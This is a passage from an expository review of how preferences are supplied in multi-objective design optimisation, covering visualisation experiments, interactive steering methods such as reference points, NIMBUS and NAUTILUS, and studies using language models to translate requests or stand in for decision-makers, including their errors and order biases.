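Abi Akle and colleagues tested this in a 2015 experiment. Thirty volunteers from research teams each chose a car three times from the same set of 40, using a different graph each time. The graphs were a parallel-coordinates plot, a table with shaded cells, and a radar chart, which arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel. Every choice followed a written brief with five properties to make large or small. One brief described a family that needs a roomy car but has to park it in a big city.

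The score for a choice was the average, over the five properties, of

(chosen car's value − worst value) / (best value − worst value),

rescaled so that the best car for the brief scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

| | Parallel coordinates | Radar chart | Shaded table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of choice (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Actions per choice | 9.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Stress (0 to 100) | 49 | 64 | 41 |
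| Certainty about the choice (0 to 100) | 56 | 50 | 64 |

The differences in quality, certainty and time taken were not statistically significant. The radar chart was the most tiring to use and the least popular. Abi Akle and colleagues recommend parallel coordinates because people using them filtered more often and paused less between actions. That is a weak reason, since the table led to equally good choices with fewer than half as many actions.

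The scoring limits what the experiment can show about human choice. It weights the five properties equally, which the briefs did not ask for, so a low score may reflect either a mistake or different priorities. A program that applied the formula would score 1 every time. The task therefore rewarded people for matching the result of a weighted sum and gave them no credit for judgement about anything outside the five numbers.

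In a second experiment, on understanding, Abi Akle, Yannou and Minel (*Design Space Visualization for Efficiency in Knowledge Discovery*, 2017) gave 42 novices two engineering problems, a pressure vessel and a disc brake, each with two objectives. For each problem they counted how many of seven regularities a person noticed, such as a dimension that takes nearly the same value in all the Pareto-optimal designs. On the vessel, people noticed an average of 6.3 with a matrix of scatter plots, 3.3 with parallel coordinates and 2.7 with a single scatter plot. The matrix also did best on the brake, but by a smaller margin. The test favoured the matrix, because many of the regularities were correlations between two quantities, which it displays directly. People who used it were also more likely to give reasons for their choice. Almost everyone in all three groups picked a Pareto-optimal design.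 In both experiments, the graph affected how people explored, but neither showed that it improved the design they chose.

### Too many designs and too few kinds

A front is usually a curve with two objectives and a surface with three, and each further objective adds a dimension. If ten designs are enough to cover a curve, the same spacing takes about 100 designs for three objectives and 100,000 for six. The figure for six objectives is ten times the number of layouts Project Discover evaluated, including dominated ones.

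Bentley (2023), a computer scientist with three decades in generative design, thinks in *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid* that whole fields of research have gone wrong by perfecting an even coverage of the front without checking how designers cope with it. When an artist he worked with heard that she might have to look through hundreds or thousands of computer-generated cells, she replied, "I'll just make them out of clay." He is equally opposed to replacing the designer. He recommends offering a small number of viable options, or a few controls for which every setting gives a workable design. However, someone still has to pick those options or controls, and the designer may never see what that person left out.

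The designs on a large front can also be similar in form. In *Can Pareto Fronts Meet the Splitting Condition?*, Thomas, Nicoletti and colleagues (2023) examined this in the design of an electric car around its battery. The software could change five dimensions of the car, including its width and wheelbase, to find the longest range for the smallest battery. The team ran NSGA-II and another algorithm, MAP-Elites, 30 times each. MAP-Elites sorts designs into cells by features that the user selects and keeps the best design in each cell, so an unusual design survives if it is the best of its kind. The team then divided the fronts into ten bands of similar driving range and measured how much each dimension varied within a band. MAP-Elites produced significantly more variation in 49 of the 50 comparisons.

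The crowding rule helps explain the difference. NSGA-II judges how similar designs are only by their objective values, so it treats two cars with different seating but the same range and battery as near-duplicates. A person might want both, because comfort is not among the objectives. But part of the result comes from the set-up. The features that defined the cells were built from the same five dimensions whose variation the researchers later measured, so MAP-Elites was in effect set up to preserve that variation. The researchers also do not report whether MAP-Elites's cars got as much range from a given battery as NSGA-II's, and a less thorough search could also leave more variety. They suggest MAP-Elites for early design, when engineers want different ideas, and NSGA-II for later stages, when regular links between dimensions and performance are more useful.

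Another way to protect variety is to compute a separate front for each basic concept. Cibulski and colleagues did this, so each of their 359 motors was Pareto-optimal among motors with the same magnet material and number of magnets. A ferrite motor stayed on the list even if a neodymium motor beat it on all five criteria. *Case studies in concept exploration and selection with s-Pareto frontiers* (Mattson, Mullur and Messac, 2009) instead compares competing concepts on one combined front, which gives a shorter list but would drop that ferrite motor.

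Clustering and filtering are the usual ways to handle too many designs. A program can show one representative from each cluster, as long as the user can open the cluster and see the rest. Otherwise X could be hidden behind C, as it was under the crowding rule. Filtering lets the person decide what to hide, and it works quickly. Matejka and colleagues illustrate one sequence of filters that reduces 1,242 stands to 186, then 77, then 6. Filtering automatically before anyone looks is riskier, because some of the stands that people found most interesting were outliers that had almost been removed.

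None of these remedies adds a design that the software never considered. Nickel, Duimering and Hurst (2022), in *Manipulating the design space to resolve trade-offs*, object that optimisation treats the formulation of the problem as fixed, while designers often change it. From interviews with designers, they identified eight ways of responding to a trade-off, some of which alter the front or avoid it. A bracket buyer who dislikes every price on the list might ask for a different alloy or move a bolt hole. Seeing the front may well prompt that idea, but the software then has to compute a new front.

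## Let a person steer the search as it runs

With an interactive method, the stakeholders in the office example could have looked at the two-floor and ten-floor buildings and asked for something in between.

Interactive methods suit the way people form preferences. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) point out in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* that preferences are local, meaning that what people would give up depends on which designs they are looking at. A buyer looking at a 4 kg bracket may gladly pay $120 to save a kilogram, but may find a 2.4 kg bracket light enough already. An a priori method requires the buyer to state preferences that hold for every bracket, whereas an interactive method only requires them to say what should change about the current one. The buyer can also take back an earlier answer after seeing what they would have to give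 up for it.

Steering also lets the software concentrate on the part of the front that interests the person. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, compared questions asked during a search with the same kind of questions asked about a finished front. A program answered in place of a person on four test problems with three to nine objectives. Asking during the search led to better designs on every problem except the one with three objectives, where the software could approximate the front well. On the other problems, the software had spent 2,500 generations of 1,500 designs on the front beforehand, but the approximation was still too coarse, so choices from it tended to improve quickly and then stall.

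### Naming a target

In the reference-point method, which goes back to Andrzej Wierzbicki, the person names the objective values they would like to reach. The software then looks for the design whose worst shortfall from that target is smallest:

minimise over *x* the largest of ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *z*ᵢ ) / *r*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the target for objective *i* and *r*ᵢ is that objective's range on the front. Specialists call this an achievement function. For the brackets, the ranges are 4 kg and $700.

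Suppose the buyer first asks for 2.5 kg at $400. No bracket meets both targets, and C comes closest. The buyer now knows that $400 buys a 3 kg bracket, decides that weight matters more than they thought, and asks for 2.3 kg at $600. This time the formula returns B.

| Design | Mass shortfall, first target | Cost shortfall, first target | Larger of the two | Larger of the two, second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
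| A | −0.125 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.429 |
| B | −0.025 | 0.229 | 0.229 | **0.025** |
| C | 0.125 | 0.000 | **0.125** | 0.175 |
| X | 0.225 | −0.064 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| D | 0.375 | −0.171 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| E | 0.875 | −0.286 | 0.875 | 0.925 |

The formula can also return X, which no weighted sum selects, if the buyer asks for 3.4 kg at $355. It works with modest targets too. For a request of 3.2 kg at $600, goal programming returned the dominated bracket F, but this formula returns B because doing better than the target counts in a design's favour.

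With two objectives, a person can easily see which way to move the target. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* that this gets much harder with more objectives, since the person could shift the target in many directions at once.

### Saying what may get worse

NIMBUS, a method that Kaisa Miettinen helped develop, starts from a design and has the person sort the objectives into five classes. The person can want an objective to improve as far as possible, improve up to a stated level, or stay as it is, or can allow it to get worse to a stated limit or change freely. If the design is already Pareto-optimal, the person has to say which objectives they would allow to get worse.

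Starting from C, the buyer might ask for less mass and let the cost rise to $500. The software finds nothing lighter within that limit and returns C again. With a limit of $600, it returns B. Without stating a price per kilogram, the buyer has learned that the next lighter bracket costs between $500 and $600.

### Starting from the worst values

Both methods move people from one Pareto-optimal design to another, so every step involves a loss. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They also tend to stay near whatever they saw first, which psychologists call anchoring. Afsar and colleagues describe an experiment with 84 students in which the starting design influenced the final choice.

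The NAUTILUS methods avoid visible losses by starting from the worst value of each objective on the front. *E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) explains that the person indicates which improvements they want most, and the software takes a step towards a suitable Pareto-optimal design. Every objective improves at each step. The software also shows the range of values that the person can still reach without worsening any objective.

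For the brackets, the starting point is 6 kg and $900. If each step goes halfway to C, the buyer sees the following:

| Point | Mass (kg) | Cost ($) | Brackets still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 900 | A, B, C, X, D, E |
| After one step | 4.50 | 650 | B, C, X, D |
| After two steps | 3.75 | 525 | C, X |

The buyer has improved both objectives twice, but can no longer reach a 2.4 kg bracket without going back. The trade-off now appears as a narrower range of reachable values instead of a worse value on one objective. A buyer who notices this can go back and choose another direction, but one who watches only the improving values may miss it, so the method could replace one bias with another. The intermediate points are also not designs, and there may be no bracket with exactly those values.

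The original NAUTILUS has to solve new optimisation problems at every step, which is slow when each evaluation needs a long simulation. E-NAUTILUS computes a set of Pareto-optimal designs beforehand and lets the person pick from a few intermediate points at each step. *NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) also starts from a precomputed front, but makes the movement continuous, so that the person sets a direction and a speed and can stop, turn or go back. Both versions spare people the wait but give up the saving in computation, because they guide the person's choice from a front that has already been computed.

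### Learning from either-or answers

Choosing the better of two designs takes less effort than setting a target. Suppose every kilogram is worth the same to a buyer. If the buyer prefers B to C, they must value a kilogram at more than $267, the trade-off rate between those two designs. If they also prefer B to A, they value it at less than $850, and these two answers are enough to single out B.

People sometimes give answers that don't match their preferences, however, so it is risky to rule out a price on the strength of one answer. A Bayesian model instead treats each answer as evidence. Huber and colleagues assume that a person prefers B to C with probability

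1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(B) − *u*(C))/λ)),

where *u* is how much the person values each design and λ sets how often they slip. When two designs are nearly equal in value, the answer is close to a coin toss.

In a simplified version for the brackets, a kilogram is worth $75, $200, $500 or $1,000 to the buyer, all four prices are equally likely at first, and λ is $50. A buyer who puts a kilogram at $200 values C $40 above B, but would still answer "B" 31% of the time. After each answer, the model multiplies the probability of each price by the chance that a buyer with that price would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to one.

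| Value of a kilogram | Best bracket | At first | After "B over C" | After "B over A" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | D | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| $200 | C | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| $500 | B | 25% | 40% | 58% |
| $1,000 | A | 25% | 43% | 15% |

Huber and colleagues ask about the pair whose better member has the highest expected value to the buyer, given the answers so far. After "B over C", that pair is A and B, so the second question compares them. Asking about B and C again comes second, with an expected value $16 lower. The rule favours pairs in which both designs are likely to be good, but under different assumptions about the buyer.

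Their actual model uses a Gaussian process, a flexible probability model over whole curves, so the value of a kilogram can vary along the front instead of staying fixed. When the questions end, the same rule can produce a short menu of designs instead of a single one. In their tests, a longer menu helped most when the simulated person had answered few questions or made mistakes.

This flexibility requires many answers. Each test began with 12 to 30 random pairs and continued with 50 chosen ones, for a total of 62 to 80 comparisons. A program can easily make that many, but an engineer might not want to. However, the search often found good designs well before the last question.

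### Steering in plain language

All these methods require people to express themselves in a set form. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, presents a system from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway that accepts ordinary sentences. It works in a loop:

1. The person types a request, such as "Find a solution between 2 and 3".
2. A language model translates the request into a scalarisation: weights, a ranking of objectives, a reference point or limits.
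3. A conventional optimiser solves the resulting problem. If it returns a design that the person has already seen, the language model adjusts the settings and tries again, up to three times.
4. The system presents the result, explains which settings it used and asks for feedback.
5. The feedback becomes part of the history that the language model consults for the next request.

The language model is only a translator here, unlike the systems that choose a design by themselves.

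In a demonstration with delivery cost and time as objectives, the user asked for a balanced plan and got one that cost €9,000 and took 36 minutes. They then asked for a time "somewhere around 30 minutes" and got 34 minutes for €25,000. They found the increase too large and asked for something in between, which gave 35 minutes for €14,000. A 30-minute plan existed, for €100,000. Ceyhan considers it sensible that the system skipped this extreme, since the user had first asked for balance. But the user had also asked for about 30 minutes, and never learned what a 30-minute plan would cost.

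Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference-point method by having a language model play the decision-maker. A value function gave each design a score. The simulated decision-maker could see the score of any design it received but not the formula, so it had to explore to learn which designs scored well. It could make up to 15 requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both played the decision-maker and ran ParetoChat.

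The test problems were packing a knapsack, with two, three or four objectives, and dividing a set into groups, with two objectives. Each method ran 30 times on each problem type. The table gives results for a linear value function, which is a weighted sum. Each percentage is the value lost by not finding the best design, where 100% would mean choosing the worst design on the front. The average number of designs viewed is in brackets.

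| Problem | NIMBUS | Reference point | ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 0.96% (14.0) | 2.82% (13.3) | 0.84% (5.3) |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 6.36% (17.8) | 1.60% (18.1) | 4.15% (6.1) |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 6.18% (14.8) | 1.58% (19.5) | 6.46% (5.6) |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 0.25% (10.5) | 0.35% (9.5) | 0.43% (5.6) |

The fronts of the three-objective knapsack problems contained nearly 5,000 designs on average, and every method got fairly close after showing a tiny fraction of them. ParetoChat showed the fewest designs, mainly because it returns one per request while the other two methods can return several. All three used a similar number of requests. With a nonlinear value function, ParetoChat lost the most value on all four problem types.

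When Ceyhan instructed the simulated decision-maker to continue for at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat's loss on three objectives fell to 1.7%. That is about as good as the reference-point method, and the decision-maker viewed 11 designs with ParetoChat instead of 18. But ParetoChat's own running time rose to 11 minutes per session, compared with half a minute for the reference-point method.

### When the translation goes wrong

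Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from the company's courier dispatch. The three objectives were total pickup delay, delivery delay and travel time to the pickups. In one city, with 349 orders and 284 couriers, the conversation went well. A balanced plan had 166 minutes of delivery delay and 340 minutes of travel. The user then looked at the extreme plans and asked for others between them. One of these cut travel to 329 minutes but added 11 minutes of delay.

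In a second city, the user wanted to know how low the delivery delay could go:

| Request | Translation | Pickup delay | Delivery delay | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | Weight of 0.8 on delivery delay | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| Minimise it further; what is the minimum? | Same weights | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| The same request again | Weight of 0.9 | 4 | 285 | 668 |
| Use the lexicographic method | Delivery delay ranked first | 10 | 285 | 668 |

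A request for the minimum calls for ranking the objectives, but the language model kept choosing weighted sums until the user named the right method. Plain language was supposed to save users from needing to know such terms. The final plan was worse than the previous one, with more pickup delay and no gain elsewhere, because the dispatch optimiser isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Later, the user asked for a plan between two others, which had pickup delays of 4 and 5 minutes, and got one with a delay of 8 minutes. The dispatch software accepts only weights and rankings, and weights halfway between two settings don't always produce results in between.

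ParetoChat displays its settings and keeps a log, so an expert can catch such errors. A manager who can't interpret the weights might wrongly conclude that 288 minutes is the minimum. Misleading someone about what is attainable is a more serious failure than an awkward interface.

### Moving targets and limits

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested an interactive method, Active-MoSH, with people. For each objective, the person sets a soft bound they would like to reach and a hard bound they won't go beyond. In one example, a doctor planning internal radiotherapy hopes to cover more than 95% of a tumour with the intended dose and insists on at least 90%.

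The system shows a few designs and the person moves one bound. A Bayesian model treats the move as a ranking, with the designs closest to the new bound at the top, and uses it to choose the next few designs. Another component checks whether relaxing a bound slightly would improve another objective, and shows the person designs they might have missed.

In the user study, 21 online workers chose AI-generated pictures for a magazine cover, trading realism against vivid colour. Each worker did four tasks, using Active-MoSH for one and pairwise comparison, full ranking or partial ranking for the others.

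- **Speed:** By the second round, Active-MoSH had brought people closer to the ideal picture than pairwise comparison or full ranking had, at the edge of statistical significance (adjusted p about 0.05). Its lead over partial ranking was not significant (p = 0.07).
- **Effort:** People rated it the most demanding method, at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the others.
- **Expressiveness:** They also rated it the best at letting them express what they wanted, at 4.25 compared with 2.58 to 3.58, although the lead over partial ranking was again not quite significant.
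- **Trust:** People said they trusted it more, but their behaviour didn't clearly confirm this. Chen and colleagues measured how soon people stopped after a good picture had appeared, and found no significant difference.

The "ideal" picture came from the researchers, whose task description implied a particular balance. The study therefore measured how quickly people could steer towards a given goal, not whether they could work out their own goal. The behavioural measure of trust is also ambiguous, since people who stop early may be confident or just tired of the task.

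### Waiting, stopping early and changing one's mind

An interactive method needs a person to be available throughout the search, which may be slow. Project Discover needed about 43 seconds per office layout, so a stakeholder who asked for a new generation of 100 layouts would have waited over an hour. Precomputing the front avoids the wait, but the person can then start steering only after the search has finished.

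People also tend to stop after surprisingly few rounds. Afsar and colleagues suggest that the stress of accepting losses may be one reason. Ceyhan adds satisfaction and fatigue, and notes that the final choice can depend on the starting point and the route taken. Stopping early is harmless if the person has found something they like and has seen enough to judge it. But in the bracket example, a buyer who accepts C in the first round never learns that B exists, whereas an a posteriori method would have shown the buyer both designs.

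Changes of mind are harder to assess, because learning is supposed to cause them. Shavarani and colleagues call changes in preferences during the search "preference drift". Drift is no problem for the basic reference-point method, which uses only the latest target. But a model that accumulates answers can treat a change of mind as a slip. Suppose the bracket buyer, after the two answers in favour of B, learns that weight hardly matters and now values a kilogram at $75. They then choose C when asked about B and C again. The model now gives a 61% probability to $200, a price the buyer never had in mind.

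Shavarani and colleagues simulated one change of preference during nine rounds of ranking and compared three policies for handling old answers. Keeping only the latest answers did worst throughout, because it discarded useful information even when nothing had changed. Discarding old answers only when the software detected a change gave the best final designs, and keeping every answer came second. However, the detector checks for a change in which objectives matter, so it could miss a buyer who still cares about mass and cost but changes the balance between them, as in the bracket example.

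### Few tests with real decision-makers

There is little direct evidence that people learn from steering and end up with a design they prefer. Afsar and colleagues reviewed 48 experiments with interactive methods. Thirty of them list human decision-makers, but 18 of those had only one, often an author of the paper. The other 12 mostly used students or university staff. Only four of the 48 involved experts in the problem being solved. In one of the few direct observations of learning, an expert on wastewater treatment tried two interactive approaches to a problem with five objectives. The expert gained more insight from the one that allowed continuous movement along the front.

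Simulated decision-makers make comparisons between methods easy to run and repeat, and they can show whether a method finds a good design when the answers it receives are informative. But most have a fixed value function, so they don't reproduce how people get tired, anchor on the first design or discover that they care about something else. Ceyhan's simulated decision-maker learns as it goes, but only about a formula set at the start.

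## Let the system supply the preferences

All the methods so far need a person to state preferences, look through designs or answer questions. In the fourth position, the system does without that person. The simplest systems use a fixed selection rule, such as taking the knee point of the front or applying the TOPSIS distance formula. Newer ones use a stand-in decision-maker, often a language model.

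The first argument for letting the system supply the preferences is that it saves time. If software designs a part in half an hour but the result waits until the next morning for approval, most of the gain is lost, and a workflow with ten such choices could take weeks. Asking people properly also takes effort. The Bayesian method Huber and colleagues tested used 62 to 80 comparisons for one choice. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* that priorities in a clinic may vary with its workload, and that collecting them from patients, doctors and managers is slow and hard to repeat.

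Many choices are also too small to justify the effort. Going from bracket X to bracket C saves 0.4 kg for $45. If a company needs only one bracket, half an hour of an engineer's time could cost more than the $45.

People are also an imperfect standard, because the first design they see can influence their choice, and they may pick C only because it looks moderate. A stand-in can be useful without matching a careful expert, because it often replaces a hurried choice or a default that nobody examined. A program can also answer the same question a thousand times, which makes its inconsistencies easier to measure than a person's.

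### A compressor blade chosen by a language model

*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that designs compressor blades from a typed request. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised programs. One program proposes blade shapes, each described by 21 numbers, and another predicts their mass flow, pressure ratio and efficiency within milliseconds. If the results fall short, the system searches for better shapes. Slower simulations of airflow and stress then check the candidates.

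During the search, the language model proposes an average design for the next batch and decides how widely to scatter new designs around it. The system scores each design with a reward:

*R* = ( Σ *wᵢSᵢ* ) / ( Σ *wᵢ* ) − Σ *vⱼPⱼ*

Here *Sᵢ* is the score on objective *i*, from 0 to 100, and *wᵢ* is its weight. *Pⱼ* is a penalty that grows with the violation of constraint *j*, and *vⱼ* is that penalty's weight. A design that the software can't evaluate gets −1,000. The formula is a weighted sum with penalties, but no person has to set the weights. The language model sets both kinds during the run, based on the design goals, the results so far and the user's requests.

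Changing weights during a run makes progress harder to judge. Suppose the reward is applied to the brackets, using the same scoring ranges as before. With equal weights, C leads with 73 points. If the language model then changes the weights to 0.3 on mass and 0.7 on cost, D leads with 77. The best reward has risen by 4 points, although the search has found no new design.

A person can influence TurboAgent at several points. The designer writes the initial requirements and constraints, and can change parameters through the interface. Expert feedback can inform the decision whether to optimise further, and people can advise on ambiguous choices. But the run doesn't have to wait for any of this. Du and colleagues report that the whole workflow takes about 30 minutes with 30 processor cores, compared with several weeks for conventional design.

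In the main demonstration, the user asked for ten designs, then for the best four. In a third request, the user told the system to compare those four on closeness to the targets, stability and stress, and to recommend one. The surge margin in the table measures how far a compressor is from a breakdown of its airflow.

| Design | Mass flow (kg/s) | Efficiency | Pressure ratio | Surge margin | Highest stress (GPa) |
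|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15.20 | 0.880 | 1.620 | – | – |
| Scheme 2 | 15.23 | 0.8789 | 1.607 | 2.90% | 14.4 |
| Scheme 3 | 15.29 | 0.8802 | 1.611 | 4.98% | 15.3 |
| Scheme 4 | 15.20 | 0.8736 | 1.588 | 3.72% | 3.95 |
| Scheme 9 | 15.35 | 0.8753 | 1.617 | 5.65% | 10.6 |

The language model recommended Scheme 9, mainly for its surge margin and pressure ratio, and described the lower efficiency as a reasonable trade-off. Scheme 9 is about half a percentage point less efficient than Scheme 3 but has 0.67 points more surge margin. An operator who runs a compressor at a steady load for years might prefer the efficiency, while one with rapidly changing loads might prefer the margin. The user had named the criteria but had not said how to trade them off.

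The stress figures are a bigger problem. The language model's comparison gave the target as "below material yield strength", the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently. The recommendation described 10.6 GPa as within design limits for advanced alloys, but common titanium and nickel alloys for compressor blades yield at roughly 1 GPa. Either the stress calculation is wrong or all four blades would fail. An engineer reviewing the choice would probably have caught this, so removing the reviewer removes a check on the calculations as well as a source of preferences.

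### Choosing from a written brief

A language model can also work from preferences that a person has written down once. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this when the list of options is too long to read.

LISTEN-U uses a weighted sum:

1. The language model reads the person's statement and gives each numerical attribute a weight.
2. Ordinary software rescales the attributes and finds the item with the highest weighted total.
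3. The language model reads the full description of that item, criticises the choice and revises the weights.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

LISTEN-T runs a tournament in which the language model picks one winner from each of several random batches of items, then chooses among the winners. With the brackets, LISTEN-T could return X, which LISTEN-U never could because no weights select it.

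For each of four tasks, an experienced person wrote down their preferences and ranked a shortlist of favourites. The language model didn't see the shortlist. Jovine and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of weights per task and counted how often the top-scoring item was on the shortlist. A low share suggests that a weighted sum can't easily express what the person wants.

| Task | Items | Shortlist | Random weights that pick from the shortlist |
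|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetable | 4,938 | 11 | 0.15% |
| Flight from Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.25% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Flight from Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 34% |

Only the exam timetables came from a multi-objective optimiser. The statement for that task ranked its goals in tiers, starting with avoiding severe clusters of exams. This ranking is close to lexicographic ordering and hard to reproduce with weights.

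Jovine and colleagues ran each procedure 40 times per task with two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both procedures tended to beat random choice, an equal-weight average and a single request to rank the whole list. LISTEN-U did best where a weighted sum suited the preferences. When the researchers removed the strict requirements from the headphones brief, the share in the last column rose to 24% and LISTEN-U improved markedly. LISTEN-T performed more consistently across tasks.

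The tournament usually leaves out the expert's favourite timetable, however well the language model judges. With 24 batches of 32 timetables, any particular timetable has only about a one-in-seven chance of appearing.

Four people also tried to make the choice using the experts' written statements. Their best picks were very good, but many of their first choices weren't on the expert's shortlist. This supports the case for automation, since handing the choice to another person is unreliable too. It also suggests that a written brief leaves out much of what its author wants.

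Another test removed the statement of preferences and left only the role and the definitions of the attributes. Llama's choices generally got worse, but Gemini's usually showed no clear difference. Gemini may therefore have relied mostly on a general idea of a good flight or a good pair of headphones. That may be enough for an ordinary buyer, but the right bracket depends on whether it is for a spacecraft or a family car.

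### A machine that imitates a decision-maker

Researchers also use stand-ins to test interactive methods without people. *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) describes a simulated decision-maker built from two neural networks. For each design, the first network sorts the objectives into classes much like those in NIMBUS, and the second supplies the levels and limits for those classes.

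The networks learn from labels that a formula computes from a target design. Suppose a researcher chooses C as the target and accepts any design within 0.2 kg and $35 of it. For D, the formula labels mass "improve" and cost "allow to get worse". For A, it swaps those labels, and for C it labels both "keep". If the researcher had chosen D as the target, the same procedure would have produced a stand-in that labels both mass and cost "keep" for D.

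Yadav and Deb used their stand-ins to compare four interactive methods on eight problems with two to eight objectives. A simple method called GUESS, in which the person keeps naming new reference points, did best overall. Earlier studies with human decision-makers had also favoured it, which is some evidence that the comparison is realistic.

A known target is an advantage for this purpose because researchers can check whether a method reaches it. But the stand-in, like the simulated user in Ceyhan's ParetoChat tests, then has only the preferences a researcher built in. A stand-in trained on C can steer a search towards C, but it can't help a buyer who doesn't yet know whether to choose C.

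In the follow-up *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers*, Yadav and Deb (2026) acknowledge that the first version assumes a person with clear and fixed preferences. Their new version estimates a probability for each class and uses those probabilities to draw a class at random, so it can give different answers about the same design. This imitates a person's inconsistency, but not the way people change their minds after learning something.

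### Language models as patients, doctors and schedulers

Boresta and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences are reliable enough to use in optimisation. They used models from the open Qwen3.5 family on two healthcare problems.

The first problem was scheduling appointments at an outpatient clinic, with three objectives: patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time between patients, and overtime. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, played three roles, representing patients, doctors and the staff who plan the schedule. In each role, it rated the importance of the three objectives from 1 to 9 for ten invented clinics under four conditions: normal, long waits, high overtime, and no description of the clinic. With 20 repeats, this gave 2,400 sets of ratings.

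The first ratings made sense. When the description showed longer waits, the average rating for waiting rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the role. High overtime in the description raised the overtime rating by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Each role also gave its own main concern more relative weight than the other two roles did.

The three roles then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they exchanged only numbers, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. Their instructions were to stay faithful to their roles and not to change their ratings merely to reach consensus. For comparison, a formula without any language model moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group average in every round. The table counts how many of the 12 role differences (three roles under four conditions) remained.

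| Stage | Clearly present | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging numbers and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Discussion also weakened the response to conditions in the clinic. The average rise in the overtime rating fell from 2.5 points to 1.0 with numbers and 1.3 with arguments. Discussion didn't reliably produce agreement either. In the high-overtime condition, the roles' weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before it. Almost all the arguments in the later rounds referred to another role's argument, but in the long-wait condition only 9% mentioned the average waiting time.

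When Boresta and colleagues applied the weights to one session with seven patients under normal conditions, these changes moved most of the burden from the patients to the doctor. The average weights before discussion selected a schedule with 86 minutes of total waiting and no idle time or overtime. After three rounds of either kind of discussion between copies of the same model, the average weights selected one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime.

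### The first option usually wins

The second problem was choosing opening hours for a minor injuries unit in an emergency department. Longer hours reduce waiting but need more staff. There were 11 configurations, none of which dominated another. Two larger models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, played a patient, a physician and an operations manager, and chose between pairs of configurations, with every pair presented in both orders.

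Boresta and colleagues fitted the choices with a formula similar to the one Huber and colleagues used, but with a term for position. It gives the probability of choosing the configuration with less waiting as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*Δ*w* − *b*Δ*c* + *gz*))),

where Δ*w* is the waiting time saved, Δ*c* is the extra opening hours, both rescaled, and *z* is 1 if that configuration comes first and −1 if it comes second. The ratio *a* / (*a* + *b*) is the weight on waiting. If position alone drives the choices, *g* is large and *a* and *b* are close to zero.

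The researchers fitted the formula on 24 pairs and tested it on the other 31. They also added five pairs in which one option was better on both outcomes, which gave ten easy questions.

| Model and role | Chose the first option | Same choice in both orders | Easy questions right | Outcomes clearly improved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 87% | 26% | 7 of 10 | No |
| 9B, physician | 90% | 19% | 9 of 10 | No |
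| 9B, operations | 85% | 23% | 8 of 10 | No |
| 27B, patient | 82% | 35% | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| 27B, physician | 82% | 29% | 10 of 10 | No |
| 27B, operations | 69% | 61% | 10 of 10 | Yes |

A decision-maker unaffected by order would choose the first option about half the time. In four of the six combinations, waiting time and opening hours did not clearly help to predict the choices once the order was known. All six wrong answers to the easy questions came when the better option was second. Earlier studies of language models as judges also found order effects, but here the choice is supposed to reveal how much one objective is worth relative to another, and an optimiser will then use that value.

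When Boresta and colleagues asked about the same pair again in the same order, the answers matched 75% to 90% of the time. A user who never reversed the order could easily mistake this consistency for a stable preference.

### How much the uncertainty matters

Boresta and colleagues then checked whether uncertainty about the weights would change any decisions. They compared the best design under the average weights with a "robust" choice, the design whose worst weighted total across a range of plausible weights is smallest. The two differed in ten of the 16 clinic comparisons and five of the six emergency-department comparisons.

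In the larger model, the average weight for the patient role led to 74 opening hours a week and an average wait of 87.8 minutes. The robust choice was 56 hours a week, with an average wait of 88.9 minutes. The uncertainty therefore determined whether the department would staff 18 extra hours a week to save about a minute of waiting.

However, the count of five depends partly on which weight is used for comparison. The average weight comes from refitting the formula to 1,000 simulated sets of answers. With the weight that best fits the actual answers, the robust choice differs in only three of the six cases, all from the smaller model. Some changes also matter little. For the larger model's operations role, the two configurations scored within 0.2% of each other at the average weight. Robust optimisation also can't make a meaningless preference useful. For the smaller model's patient and physician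 roles, the plausible weight on waiting ran from 0 to 1, so the robust choice was the same for both and didn't reflect either role.

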